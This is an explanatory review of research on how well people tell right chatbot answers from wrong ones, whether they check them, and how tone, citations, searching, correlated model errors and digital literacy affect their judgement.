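Before looking anything up, a reader can judge a chatbot's answer by how well it fits what they already know, how it is written, whether it cites sources and how good the tool has seemed in the past. In several experiments, people who relied mainly on such cues did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Many of these cues make an answer more believable whether or not it is right. People also reject many right answers, so the common claim that they blindly trust chatbots is too simple.

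### Discrimination and response bias

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two readers, Anna and Ben, each accept 80 of them. Anna accepts 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so she catches 12 of the 20 errors. Ben accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so he catches only 4. A survey of how often they accept a chatbot's answers would show no difference between them.

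Anna has more discrimination than Ben, meaning that she is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists distinguish discrimination from response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject answers. Ben has no discrimination, since he accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, 80%. If he became more suspicious and accepted only 40% of each, he would catch 12 errors, as many as Anna, but he would also reject 48 right answers, while she rejects eight.

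To measure discrimination, researchers start with two proportions. The hit rate is the share of right answers that a person accepts, which for Anna is 72 out of 80, or 0.90. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that the person accepts, which for her is 8 out of 20, or 0.40. The researchers then convert each proportion to a z-score, which is its position on a bell curve. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1. The sensitivity measure d′ ("d-prime") is the difference between the two scores:

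d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Anna's d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25), or 1.53. Ben's two rates are equal, so his d′ is zero both before and after he becomes suspicious. A negative d′ would mean that someone is more likely to accept wrong answers than right ones.

Response bias has its own measure, c, the average of the two z-scores with the sign reversed. Ben's c changes from −0.84, a strong tendency to accept answers, to +0.25, a mild tendency to reject them.

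Many studies report only how often people agree with an AI system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that this is a poor measure of judgement because a person can do well with a very accurate system by accepting everything it says.

### How well readers do

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers can judge an answer from its text. In the first main experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 answers to exam or trivia questions, with the models' default explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

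The team measured discrimination, the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.50 and perfect judgement 1. Readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence, which the team calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers, scored 0.75 to 0.78. Under the usual statistical assumptions, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for the readers and about 1 for the models. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that the explanations did not convey to readers.

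The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. They were wrong unusually often, on 37% to 50% of questions, because the team picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely. People using current chatbots encounter far fewer errors, but they aren't necessarily better at spotting the ones that remain, which may be subtler.

### Prior knowledge and plausibility

Prior knowledge should be the most reliable cue, but people often ask a chatbot because they lack it. After judging each of the model's exam answers, participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues gave their own. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. On the questions where they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so relying on their own knowledge made them slightly less accurate.

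People who don't know a subject can still judge whether an answer sounds plausible, but this fails when the truth is surprising. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, chose 12 factual questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had got right, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young (echidnas also lay eggs). When participants saw a chatbot's answer with no explanation or sources, they agreed with 67% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones, a d′ of −0.33, where 0 would mean they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Judging by plausibility probably works better on more ordinary questions.

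Familiarity is a similar cue. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) reports a study in Poland in which 405 people rated the credibility of two true and two false health texts. The false claims seemed newer to them, so novelty was a reasonable warning sign. But people who found a false claim familiar also tended to believe it slightly more. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign that the statement is true.

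### Length, fluency and confident wording

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The 179 participants had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score for this ability, called discrimination, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest replies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

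Readers can't use fluency to tell right answers from wrong ones, because nearly everything a chatbot writes is fluent. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests that fluency may also make readers overestimate their own understanding, because reading a fluent explanation can feel much like understanding it. Someone who has just read four clear paragraphs on blood thinners may feel qualified to judge whether the paragraphs are correct.

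In the experiment, participants judged answers that began "I am not sure" much less likely to be right than answers that began "I am sure". This helps readers only if the wording reflects how likely the model is to be wrong. At first it did not, because the team used every style of wording for every question. When the team analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

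When an AI system states its confidence as a percentage, the figure can be as unreliable as confidence expressed in words. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another answered nitrogen, which is correct, with 87%. Across the tournaments, when the humans and an AI system disagreed, choosing between their answers by stated confidence worked about as well as tossing a coin.

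Gor and colleagues also found that coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question in an explanation predicted that the answer was right. But players were swayed more by surface similarity and quotations.

### Conversational form

The same text can seem more credible in a chat window than on a web page. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this with 1,222 people in total. Each person saw short texts in one of three forms: a Wikipedia page, a recording of ChatGPT typing, or a video of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa speaking. Half of the texts contained errors, some of which a reader could spot without knowing the subject. For example, one text advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises to avoid being noticed.

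In two experiments by Anderl and colleagues, participants rated accurate texts as more credible than inaccurate ones, but the gap was smaller for Alexa than for Wikipedia in both experiments. The evidence about ChatGPT is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the gap was significantly smaller for ChatGPT than for Wikipedia only in the second experiment. Removing the brand names made no difference. When asked about sources in general, participants rated online encyclopaedias as the most trustworthy, yet they found the same text more credible when an assistant presented it.

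Ease of reading probably doesn't explain any difference between ChatGPT and Wikipedia, because participants found the two about equally easy to follow. But they felt more as though they were dealing with an intelligent being when they watched ChatGPT. Anderl and colleagues suggest that people carry over a habit from human conversation of assuming that the other person is trying to tell the truth. This part of the evidence is only correlational, and participants watched the exchanges without taking part.

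Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero published a similar test in November 2026. They presented each health text as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post, and participants rated its credibility from 1 to 5.

| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Forum post | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

Format made no significant difference to the ratings of true texts, but people found false texts more credible when they were presented as a conversation. This effect was larger for the forum than for ChatGPT, so it isn't specific to AI. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because the article came with a photograph and the forum post had a username that hinted at health expertise. The study also used only two false texts, one promoting urine therapy and one claiming that 80% of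 patients with high blood pressure need no medication. Four fifths of the participants were women, and many were students.

According to a Penn State interview about research on trust in ChatGPT and Wikipedia, people trusted Wikipedia because anyone can correct it, and ChatGPT because they could have a human-like conversation with it. Only the first is a reason to expect fewer errors.

### Explanations, contradictions and citations

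Kim and colleagues tested explanations and citations separately. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half of the answers were wrong, but the participants didn't know this. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

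| What accompanied the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

The last column applies the formula for d′ to the study's overall percentages, so it is only a rough guide to individual readers. An explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, so it mostly changed response bias. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they improved discrimination between the two. Even then, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

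The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted Theta's wrong answers. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when the linked sources contradicted it. Citations in everyday use are less dependable, and an unopened link is weak evidence. Yet just seeing links seems to reassure people. Several participants said that sources made an answer more credible, and even when Theta was wrong, links raised average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7.

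Contradictions in an explanation were a better warning sign. They appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of those for right answers. One explanation said that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain some of this gap. Checking for contradictions will catch some errors, but most of the explanations for wrong answers in this study had none.

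### Past experience with the tool

Experience helps people judge answers if they find out whether earlier ones were right. The quiz players in the study by Gor and colleagues could see which AI systems had scored. In one part of the game, AI teammates could answer without human approval, and a team could mute one that it distrusted. A system's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether its team muted it, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have without it. However, 73% of the decisions to mute came later than the ideal moment. In another part of the game, where teams decided whether to adopt AI suggestions, the share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% as the rounds went on.

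Most people who use chatbots get no such feedback. *Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that prior experience was one of the main influences on trust in health information from language models, but experience may not improve judgement. In the Polish study, frequent chatbot users were about as likely as other people to believe the false texts in the ChatGPT format. Only 146 people saw that format, so the study could have missed a small effect.

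### When a chatbot is wrong and a search engine isn't

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared a search engine with a tool built on GPT-3.5. In spring 2023, they randomly gave 90 Americans one of the two and asked them to choose between two cars five times, each time looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. They call the GPT-3.5 tool LLM-based search, but it did not search the web, so it was closer to an early chatbot than to today's AI search.

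The model was usually right about the cars in the first four tasks. For the last task, the researchers picked a Toyota whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong because it confused the figures for seats up and seats folded down.

| | GPT-3.5 tool | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice, first four tasks | 95% | 92% |
| Right choice, last task | 47% | 93% |
| Average time per task | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
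| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

On the last task, 27 of the 51 people using the GPT-3.5 tool got wrong information, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 got right information and all chose the right car. They differed in how they had asked. People who pasted in the whole question mostly got the wrong answer, while the 11 who broke it into four or more queries all got the right one. Afterwards, the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, which suggests that people who had seen wrong figures did not notice.

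This is strong evidence that a wrong answer from a chatbot can mislead people who would have chosen correctly with a search engine. It doesn't show that people judge web pages better than chatbot answers, because the researchers didn't give the search group a page with the wrong cargo space. The 47% also doesn't estimate how people would do today, because the researchers chose a task that GPT-3.5 was likely to get wrong, and a current chatbot could look up the figure.

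Chatbots do better in comparisons that aren't designed to make them fail. NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making* describes an experiment in which 1,503 Americans used ChatGPT or Google to choose the best of three smartphones or theme parks. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT users in this experiment visited fewer other websites and chose no worse. It also describes a study by Si and colleagues in which people assessed claims using either ChatGPT or Wikipedia passages. ChatGPT users were faster and about as accurate overall, but they did worse when its explanations were wrong. A chatbot can therefore look harmless on average even if the few people who got a wrong answer did much worse than they would have with another source.

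### People also reject right answers

People often turn down good advice from AI, so they do not trust it blindly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined 10 datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists assessing skin lesions and other participants judging news headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's first judgement, the person switched to its answer in only 34% of cases where the AI was right and 20% where it was wrong. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.43 and a response bias (c) of about +0.63, which indicates a clear lean towards rejecting the AI's advice.

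In 100 typical decisions, the AI would correctly contradict the person about 21 times, and the person would stick to their mistake in about 14 of them. It would wrongly contradict the person about 13 times, and the person would switch to the wrong answer in about three. Ignoring good advice therefore produced several times as many errors as switching to a wrong answer on bad advice. In about 10 more decisions, the AI would confirm a mistake the person had already made, so it would be wrong in about 23 of the 100.

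The quiz experts were generally good at using AI suggestions, but much less so when an AI agreed with their own wrong answer. Overall, they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a right suggestion, and replaced their own right answer with a wrong one 1.7% of the time. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of its two AI teammates agreed with it, the team rejected right suggestions 64.5% of the time.

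People who are experts, or who think they are, can be more likely to reject correct advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a suggestion without an explanation, tutors got about 21% of decisions wrong despite a correct suggestion, compared with 13% for the others. When the AI explained its reasoning in writing, there was no significant difference between the groups. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted.

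These findings seem to conflict with those of Kim and Spatharioti, whose participants accepted most or all of the wrong answers they saw. The order of answering probably explains much of the difference. In the quiz and in the data that Berger and colleagues used to measure switching, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. In the experiments by Kim and Spatharioti, people had little idea of the answer until the AI gave one. Many of the systems in the 10 datasets also gave only a verdict or a probability, which is less persuasive than a paragraph of explanation. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is more like Kim and Spatharioti's participants.

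Even there, "blind trust" is only partly accurate. Whether an answer was right barely affected the judgement of Kim's participants, but they did not trust everything. They rejected between 20% and 33% of the right answers, depending on what came with them. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people each put three questions to ChatGPT itself. They ended up agreeing with 33 of its 34 right first answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones, which is closer to blind trust, though the numbers are very small.

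General suspicion is a poor substitute for being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, especially when a chatbot is usually right. If 97 of its 100 answers are right and Ben rejects a fifth of them at random, he will reject about 19 right answers and probably no more than one wrong one. That would not be worthwhile for questions about football, but it may be for the man who takes warfarin, because doubting a right answer means calling a pharmacist, while believing a wrong one could cause serious bleeding.

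## Whether people check answers and whether checking helps

Researchers recorded what people did after reading a chatbot's answers. Most looked up either every answer or none. They were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, and opening ordinary web pages didn't noticeably help them catch its mistakes. Other experiments found that searching can strengthen a false belief. Checking can work if a person finds a better source than the chatbot, but it takes too long to do for every answer.

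### What people say about clicking links

A person can accept a chatbot's error because they don't suspect it, don't look it up, look it up and find nothing useful, or find the truth and still follow the chatbot. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on these steps. Nearly every study measured the final decision, but few measured suspicion or checking directly.

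How often people click through to sources gives some idea of how often they check chatbot answers. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 9% of all respondents said they use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they do so and always or often click through to the original source. This means about 44% of people who get news from chatbots say they regularly open the sources, though the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 53% because both survey figures are rounded.

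The equivalent figures were 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. They are higher largely because more people get news that way, so the difference doesn't show that chatbot users are less willing to click.

Chatbot users who click through to a source are not always checking the answer. Of those who click through, 51% said they do so because they want more detail. They were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news or find out more about the source.

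The Reuters Institute warns that survey respondents may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds responsible. In the browsing records that Shi and colleagues studied, only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded click. This low rate doesn't prove that respondents exaggerate, because the records cover every use of ChatGPT, while the survey asked keen followers of the news about news. Someone who clicks once in ten conversations might also honestly call that "often".

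In a British survey by the polling company Ipsos, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, which is lower than the Reuters figure (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). The survey was part of a study by a publishers' trade body, which has an interest in showing that chatbots reduce visits to its members' sites. None of these figures shows whether people are more likely to check wrong answers than correct ones.

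### An experiment that recorded checking

Yazan and colleagues designed an experiment that could show whether people check a chatbot's answers and whether checking helps. They gave people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which included links. The team had used GPT-4.1 to prepare a right answer (Colombia, in this example) and a wrong one (Venezuela) to each question. Each person saw right answers to three questions and wrong answers to the other three, chosen at random, without knowing that half were wrong.

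Participants could send the chatbot further messages, press a button that opened Google's results without an AI summary, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The team analysed 199 participants after excluding people who were inattentive or made no real effort.

The team counted chatbots and AI summaries as AI pages and everything else as ordinary pages. 82 people opened at least one ordinary page for every one of the six questions, 63 never opened any, and 54 opened one for some questions but not others. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether people opened an ordinary page, opened an AI page or wrote back to the chatbot. People who can't tell from the text that an answer is wrong have no more reason to check it than a correct one.

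More participants said they checked selectively than actually did so. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, most often when an answer sounded wrong, but only 54 looked up some answers and not others. Some of the 115 may have found all six questions suspicious, or none of them, and so checked every answer or no answers.

Only 1% of the ordinary pages people opened came from links in the chatbot's answers. People usually ran their own search instead, so counting clicks on a chatbot's links will miss most checking.

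Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of who checked. In the team's model, people one standard deviation above average on trust (about one point on a seven-point scale) had about one fifteenth the odds of opening an ordinary page, compared with people of average trust who otherwise had the same tendency to check. Across the whole sample, a standard approximation puts their odds at a little under half those of people with average trust. But the team measured trust after the questions, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found errors.

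The experiment may overstate how often people check, since every page had a search button and participants knew that the extension was recording them. It may also understate it, because they had little to gain from checking. They were paid £12.50 an hour, and the reward of 10p per question equals about 29 seconds of that pay. Many people dropped out on learning that they had to install the extension, and two thirds of those who stayed had a degree. The split between people who always check and people who never do is therefore more informative than the exact size of each group.

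### Whether checking made people more accurate

The team reports its results as changes in log-odds, which are easier to read as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30% chance is odds of 0.43. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, while a ratio of 1.5 raises those odds from 0.43 to 0.64, or a 39% chance.

| When the chatbot was wrong | Odds ratio | 95% range |
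|---|---|---|
| *Choosing the right answer* | | |
| Higher chatbot literacy | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Higher trust in chatbots | 0.7 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| More AI pages opened | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| More ordinary pages opened | 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| *Agreeing with the chatbot* | | |
| Higher trust in chatbots | 2.0 | 1.4 to 3.0 |
| Warm chatbot instead of neutral | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 |

Each ratio, except the one for the warm chatbot, is for an increase of one standard deviation. For someone with a 30% chance of finding the right answer, higher trust would reduce that chance to about 23%.

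Chatbot literacy here means how familiar people said they were with seven terms, such as "hallucination" and "prompt". People with higher scores did not check answers significantly more often, and they were not significantly less likely to agree with a wrong answer. They seem to have done better because they chose better among the other three options after rejecting the chatbot's answer.

People who opened more ordinary pages were no more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Those who opened more AI pages were more accurate overall (odds ratio 1.2), and Yazan and colleagues suggest checking answers with other AI tools. The evidence for this is weak, since opening more AI pages had no significant benefit when the first chatbot was wrong. The benefit appeared mainly when the first chatbot was right (odds ratio 1.7), perhaps because a second AI reassured people about a correct answer.

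The team also compared each person's results across different questions. People who generally opened more AI pages were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they opened more than usual. This suggests that people who consult several AI tools differ from others in some way that helps them, and that the extra pages may not themselves improve accuracy.

People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were slightly less accurate overall than others. Their odds of answering correctly were about 2.5 times as high when the chatbot was wrong, but only about a fifth as high when it was right.

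### The effect of a friendly tone

Some participants got a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same answers and links but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep exploring the topic. The warm version roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. If 40% of people accepted a wrong answer from the neutral version, about 58% would accept it from the warm one, though the range in the table shows that the effect could be much smaller or larger.

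The estimated effect of a friendly tone was nearly as large for right answers (a ratio of 1.9) as for wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that only the effect for wrong answers was statistically significant, but the effect for right answers only just missed significance. A friendly tone probably makes people more inclined to accept any answer, rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The tone had no detectable effect on how often people checked. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned it when they explained their decisions, and four of them disliked it.

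The chatbot's friendly tone did not significantly reduce people's accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. One reason may be that each question had three wrong options, so people who accepted the chatbot's mistake because of its tone might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer.

### When a search backs up a false claim

A check can fail because the web contains the same mistake. For each question in the experiment, Yazan and colleagues used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Someone who looked up plant biodiversity could have found a Wikipedia article that also ranked Venezuela above Colombia, so even a careful check might have confirmed the error.

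This makes the experiment a hard test of whether checking helps. In the earlier car-buying experiment, a quick search would probably have exposed the GPT-3.5 tool's mistake, since nearly everyone with a search engine avoided it. A search should also help when a chatbot has invented a source, because the source won't turn up.

The best evidence that searching can mislead people comes from research on news. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments run in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. The researchers showed people popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and asked whether the main claim was true. They encouraged or required some people to search online first. They took the correct answer to be the most common verdict from a panel of professional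 fact-checkers who rated the same articles.

| Change after searching, in percentage points | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with other people | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As in 2, three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, Covid-19 articles only | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
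| 5. As in 1, with browsing recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

In the first experiment, searching raised the share of false articles that people rated as true from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article as false changed their rating to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true changed to false.

Searching also raised belief in true articles. In the first and fifth experiments, belief in true articles rose at least as much as belief in false ones, so searching seems mainly to have made people more willing to believe whatever they had read. In the middle three experiments, belief in false articles rose more, but belief in true articles had less room to rise because most people already believed the ones from mainstream outlets.

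The fifth experiment used a browser extension to record people's Google results. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. The results weren't randomly assigned, because people chose their own search terms, but the difference fits an explanation known as a data void. Reputable outlets often ignore a false story, so the pages that match its wording are mostly copies of it or articles from similar sites.

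One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of people's searches for "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of their searches for "famine" without the word "engineered".

Copying the headline or web address of a false article into Google had a similar effect. Of these searches, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Excluding the original article from the results narrowed the gap, but only to 57% against 18%. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search this way and to encounter unreliable sites. Those one standard deviation lower in digital literacy were 3.4 percentage points more likely to search with the headline or address, a sizeable difference given that only about 9% of searches used either.

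These experiments did not test how people check a chatbot's answer. The articles were often hard to judge, and even the fact-checkers agreed only moderately. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles with a clear verdict, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. Google may also handle such searches better now than in 2021. Still, someone who pastes a chatbot's sentence into a search engine could have the same problem, because the results will favour pages that use the same words. Health services have written at length about common questions, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, so data voids should be rare for these.

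Other studies found no harm from searching. In a small 2023 study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching online. Their average score for content fell from 2.2 to 1.9, though they had found the videos fairly unconvincing to begin with. A much larger trial with 2,666 German adults, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, tested two ways of teaching people to check. One group learned to look up what others say about a source, and another learned to search for evidence about a claim. Neither method backfired, and both groups became slightly better at telling reliable information from unreliable, though some of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

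The value of searching depends on what people find, and searching doesn't generally make them more gullible. The German trial suggests that brief instruction can prevent harm, even if it doesn't help much.

### Asking a second chatbot

Checking a chatbot's answer with a second chatbot is quicker than looking through a list of web pages, but both chatbots may make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

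Suppose two chatbots each get 10 questions in 100 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about one question. If they tend to get similar questions wrong, both might be wrong on six, and at the 60% rate they would give the same wrong answer to three or four of those six. A person who treated agreement as proof would miss about a third of the first chatbot's errors. The other six or so would show up as disagreements, which are a good reason to look further.

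Newer models have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models without web access. On the multiple-choice questions, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 models gave the right answer on 84% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Chatbots that search the web may give more varied answers because they find different pages, but they can also repeat the same bad page.

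### The cost of checking every answer

In the car-buying experiment, people took about 1.6 minutes per task with the GPT-3.5 tool and 3.4 minutes with a search engine. Checking the tool's answer by repeating the whole task with a search engine would bring the total to about five minutes, which is longer than using the search engine alone. At these speeds, the tool saves time only for people who check fewer than about half of its answers this way.

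Most questions are simpler than choosing a car, but at three minutes a check, a person who asks ten questions a day would still spend half an hour a day checking, or more than 180 hours a year. Three minutes may only be enough to check the main claim in each answer, since a typical AI Overview makes about 13 claims.

Checking answers is harder for some people than for others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists unreliable internet connections, expensive mobile data, paywalls and a lack of local reference sources as obstacles. Checking also takes longer for people who read slowly.

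The value of checking an answer depends on how likely the check is to catch an error and how much that error would cost. Suppose a check takes three minutes, worth about 63p at the hourly rate in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, and detects half of wrong answers. If 14% of answers are wrong, as in the test of voting questions, one check in 14 catches an error. Checking is then worthwhile if a wrong answer would cost more than about £9. If only 1% are wrong, one check in 200 catches an error, and a wrong answer would have to cost more than about £125.

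Checking can also lead people to give up right answers. If checking corrected half of all wrong answers but made people abandon one in 100 right ones, then among 1,000 answers with a 14% error rate, it would correct 70 errors and lose about nine right answers. With a 1% error rate, it would correct five and lose about ten, so a person who checked everything would end up with more wrong answers than one who checked nothing. These rates are assumptions, but the more accurate chatbots become, the more reliable checking has to be to do more good than harm.

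People can reasonably accept most answers about recipes or football and check those where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. Checking is also more likely to find an error on subjects where chatbots are often out of date or miss local differences, such as benefit rates and voting deadlines. The official page for these is usually easy to find, which makes the check quicker and more likely to succeed. Choosing what to check by subject also works better than waiting for an answer to sound wrong, because wrong answers often sound right.

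The man who takes warfarin should check the answer even if the chance that it's wrong is only 1%, because serious bleeding would do him harm worth far more than £125. He should ask a pharmacist rather than a second chatbot, because a pharmacist is less likely to make the same mistake as the first chatbot and can ask what else he takes.

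## What low digital literacy changes

People with weak digital skills are less likely to use a chatbot, but those who do seem to look things up about as often as other users. In 2024, some models gave worse answers when the prompt described the user as poorly educated. Newer models give about equally complete answers with or without a similar description, but they can leave out a warning when asked for a short, simple answer. It is harder to say whether less skilled people miss more errors, because researchers have mostly asked people to rate their own skills.

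### Who uses chatbots

Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025 for *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*. They shared the questionnaire through social media, mailing lists, messaging apps and newspapers, and encouraged people to pass it on. Anyone could take part, so people interested in AI were probably more likely to answer.

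The sample is far from typical of Italy. About 69% of respondents were graduates, compared with roughly 15% of the population, and 80% had used a chatbot in the previous 12 months. Even among those aged 65 and over, 61% had used one, whereas Pew found that 23% of Americans that age use chatbots. Savoldi and colleagues reweighted the results by gender, age and region, which barely changed them, but not by education, where the sample differs most from the population. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how many Italians use chatbots but more useful for comparing groups.

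| Age | Used a chatbot in the past year | Activities per user | Users' rating of their ability to recognise errors (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 92% | 6.4 | 0.54 |
| 35–54 | 85% | 6.2 | 0.56 |
| 55–64 | 77% | 5.2 | 0.39 |
| 65 and over | 61% | 4.0 | −0.10 |

After adjustment for skills, income and other characteristics, the odds of using a chatbot in the study were one-fifth as high for people aged 65 and over as for people under 35. Graduates had 48% higher odds than non-graduates. Women had half the odds of men, and the gap grew from about 4 percentage points among the youngest to nearly 14 among the oldest. Differences in skills, education and income explained about a third of the gender gap.

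People were also more likely to use a chatbot if they had used more of five older language tools, such as machine translation and voice assistants. Each extra tool was associated with 72% higher odds of using a chatbot, so someone who had used three had about five times the odds of someone who had used none.

The strongest predictor was self-rated literacy. People said how far they agreed with six statements, such as that they could recognise errors in language technologies. Those who strongly agreed with all six had about 21 times the odds of using a chatbot compared with those who strongly disagreed with all six. Moving one step up the five-point scale on every statement roughly doubled the odds. Some of this link must exist because using a chatbot makes people more familiar with the technology, as Savoldi and colleagues point out.

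Of the 373 people who had not used a chatbot, 19% did not know that chatbots existed and 21% did not know how to use one. Many of the others preferred not to use one or saw no need. When asked what might change their minds, 43% chose education and support. Low skill therefore keeps some people away from chatbots, so they avoid the errors but also miss any help chatbots could give.

### What less skilled people use chatbots for

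Among people who already use a chatbot, skill hardly predicts how often they use it to look things up. Savoldi and colleagues asked users how often they used chatbots for each of six purposes and scored the answers from 0 (never) to 3 (weekly). Requests for facts or instructions ("information retrieval") averaged 2.06, or about once a month.

Users aged 65 and over used chatbots to look up information more often than otherwise similar users under 35. The gap was 0.33 points on the frequency scale, equivalent to one in three older users moving up a step, such as from monthly to weekly use. People with training in AI, which could include watching videos at home, differed from those without it by only 0.004 points. The true difference could be as large as about 0.13 in either direction, which is still small. Self-rated literacy made no detectable difference either, though that estimate is less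 precise. People with training did use chatbots more often for learning, writing and finding ideas.

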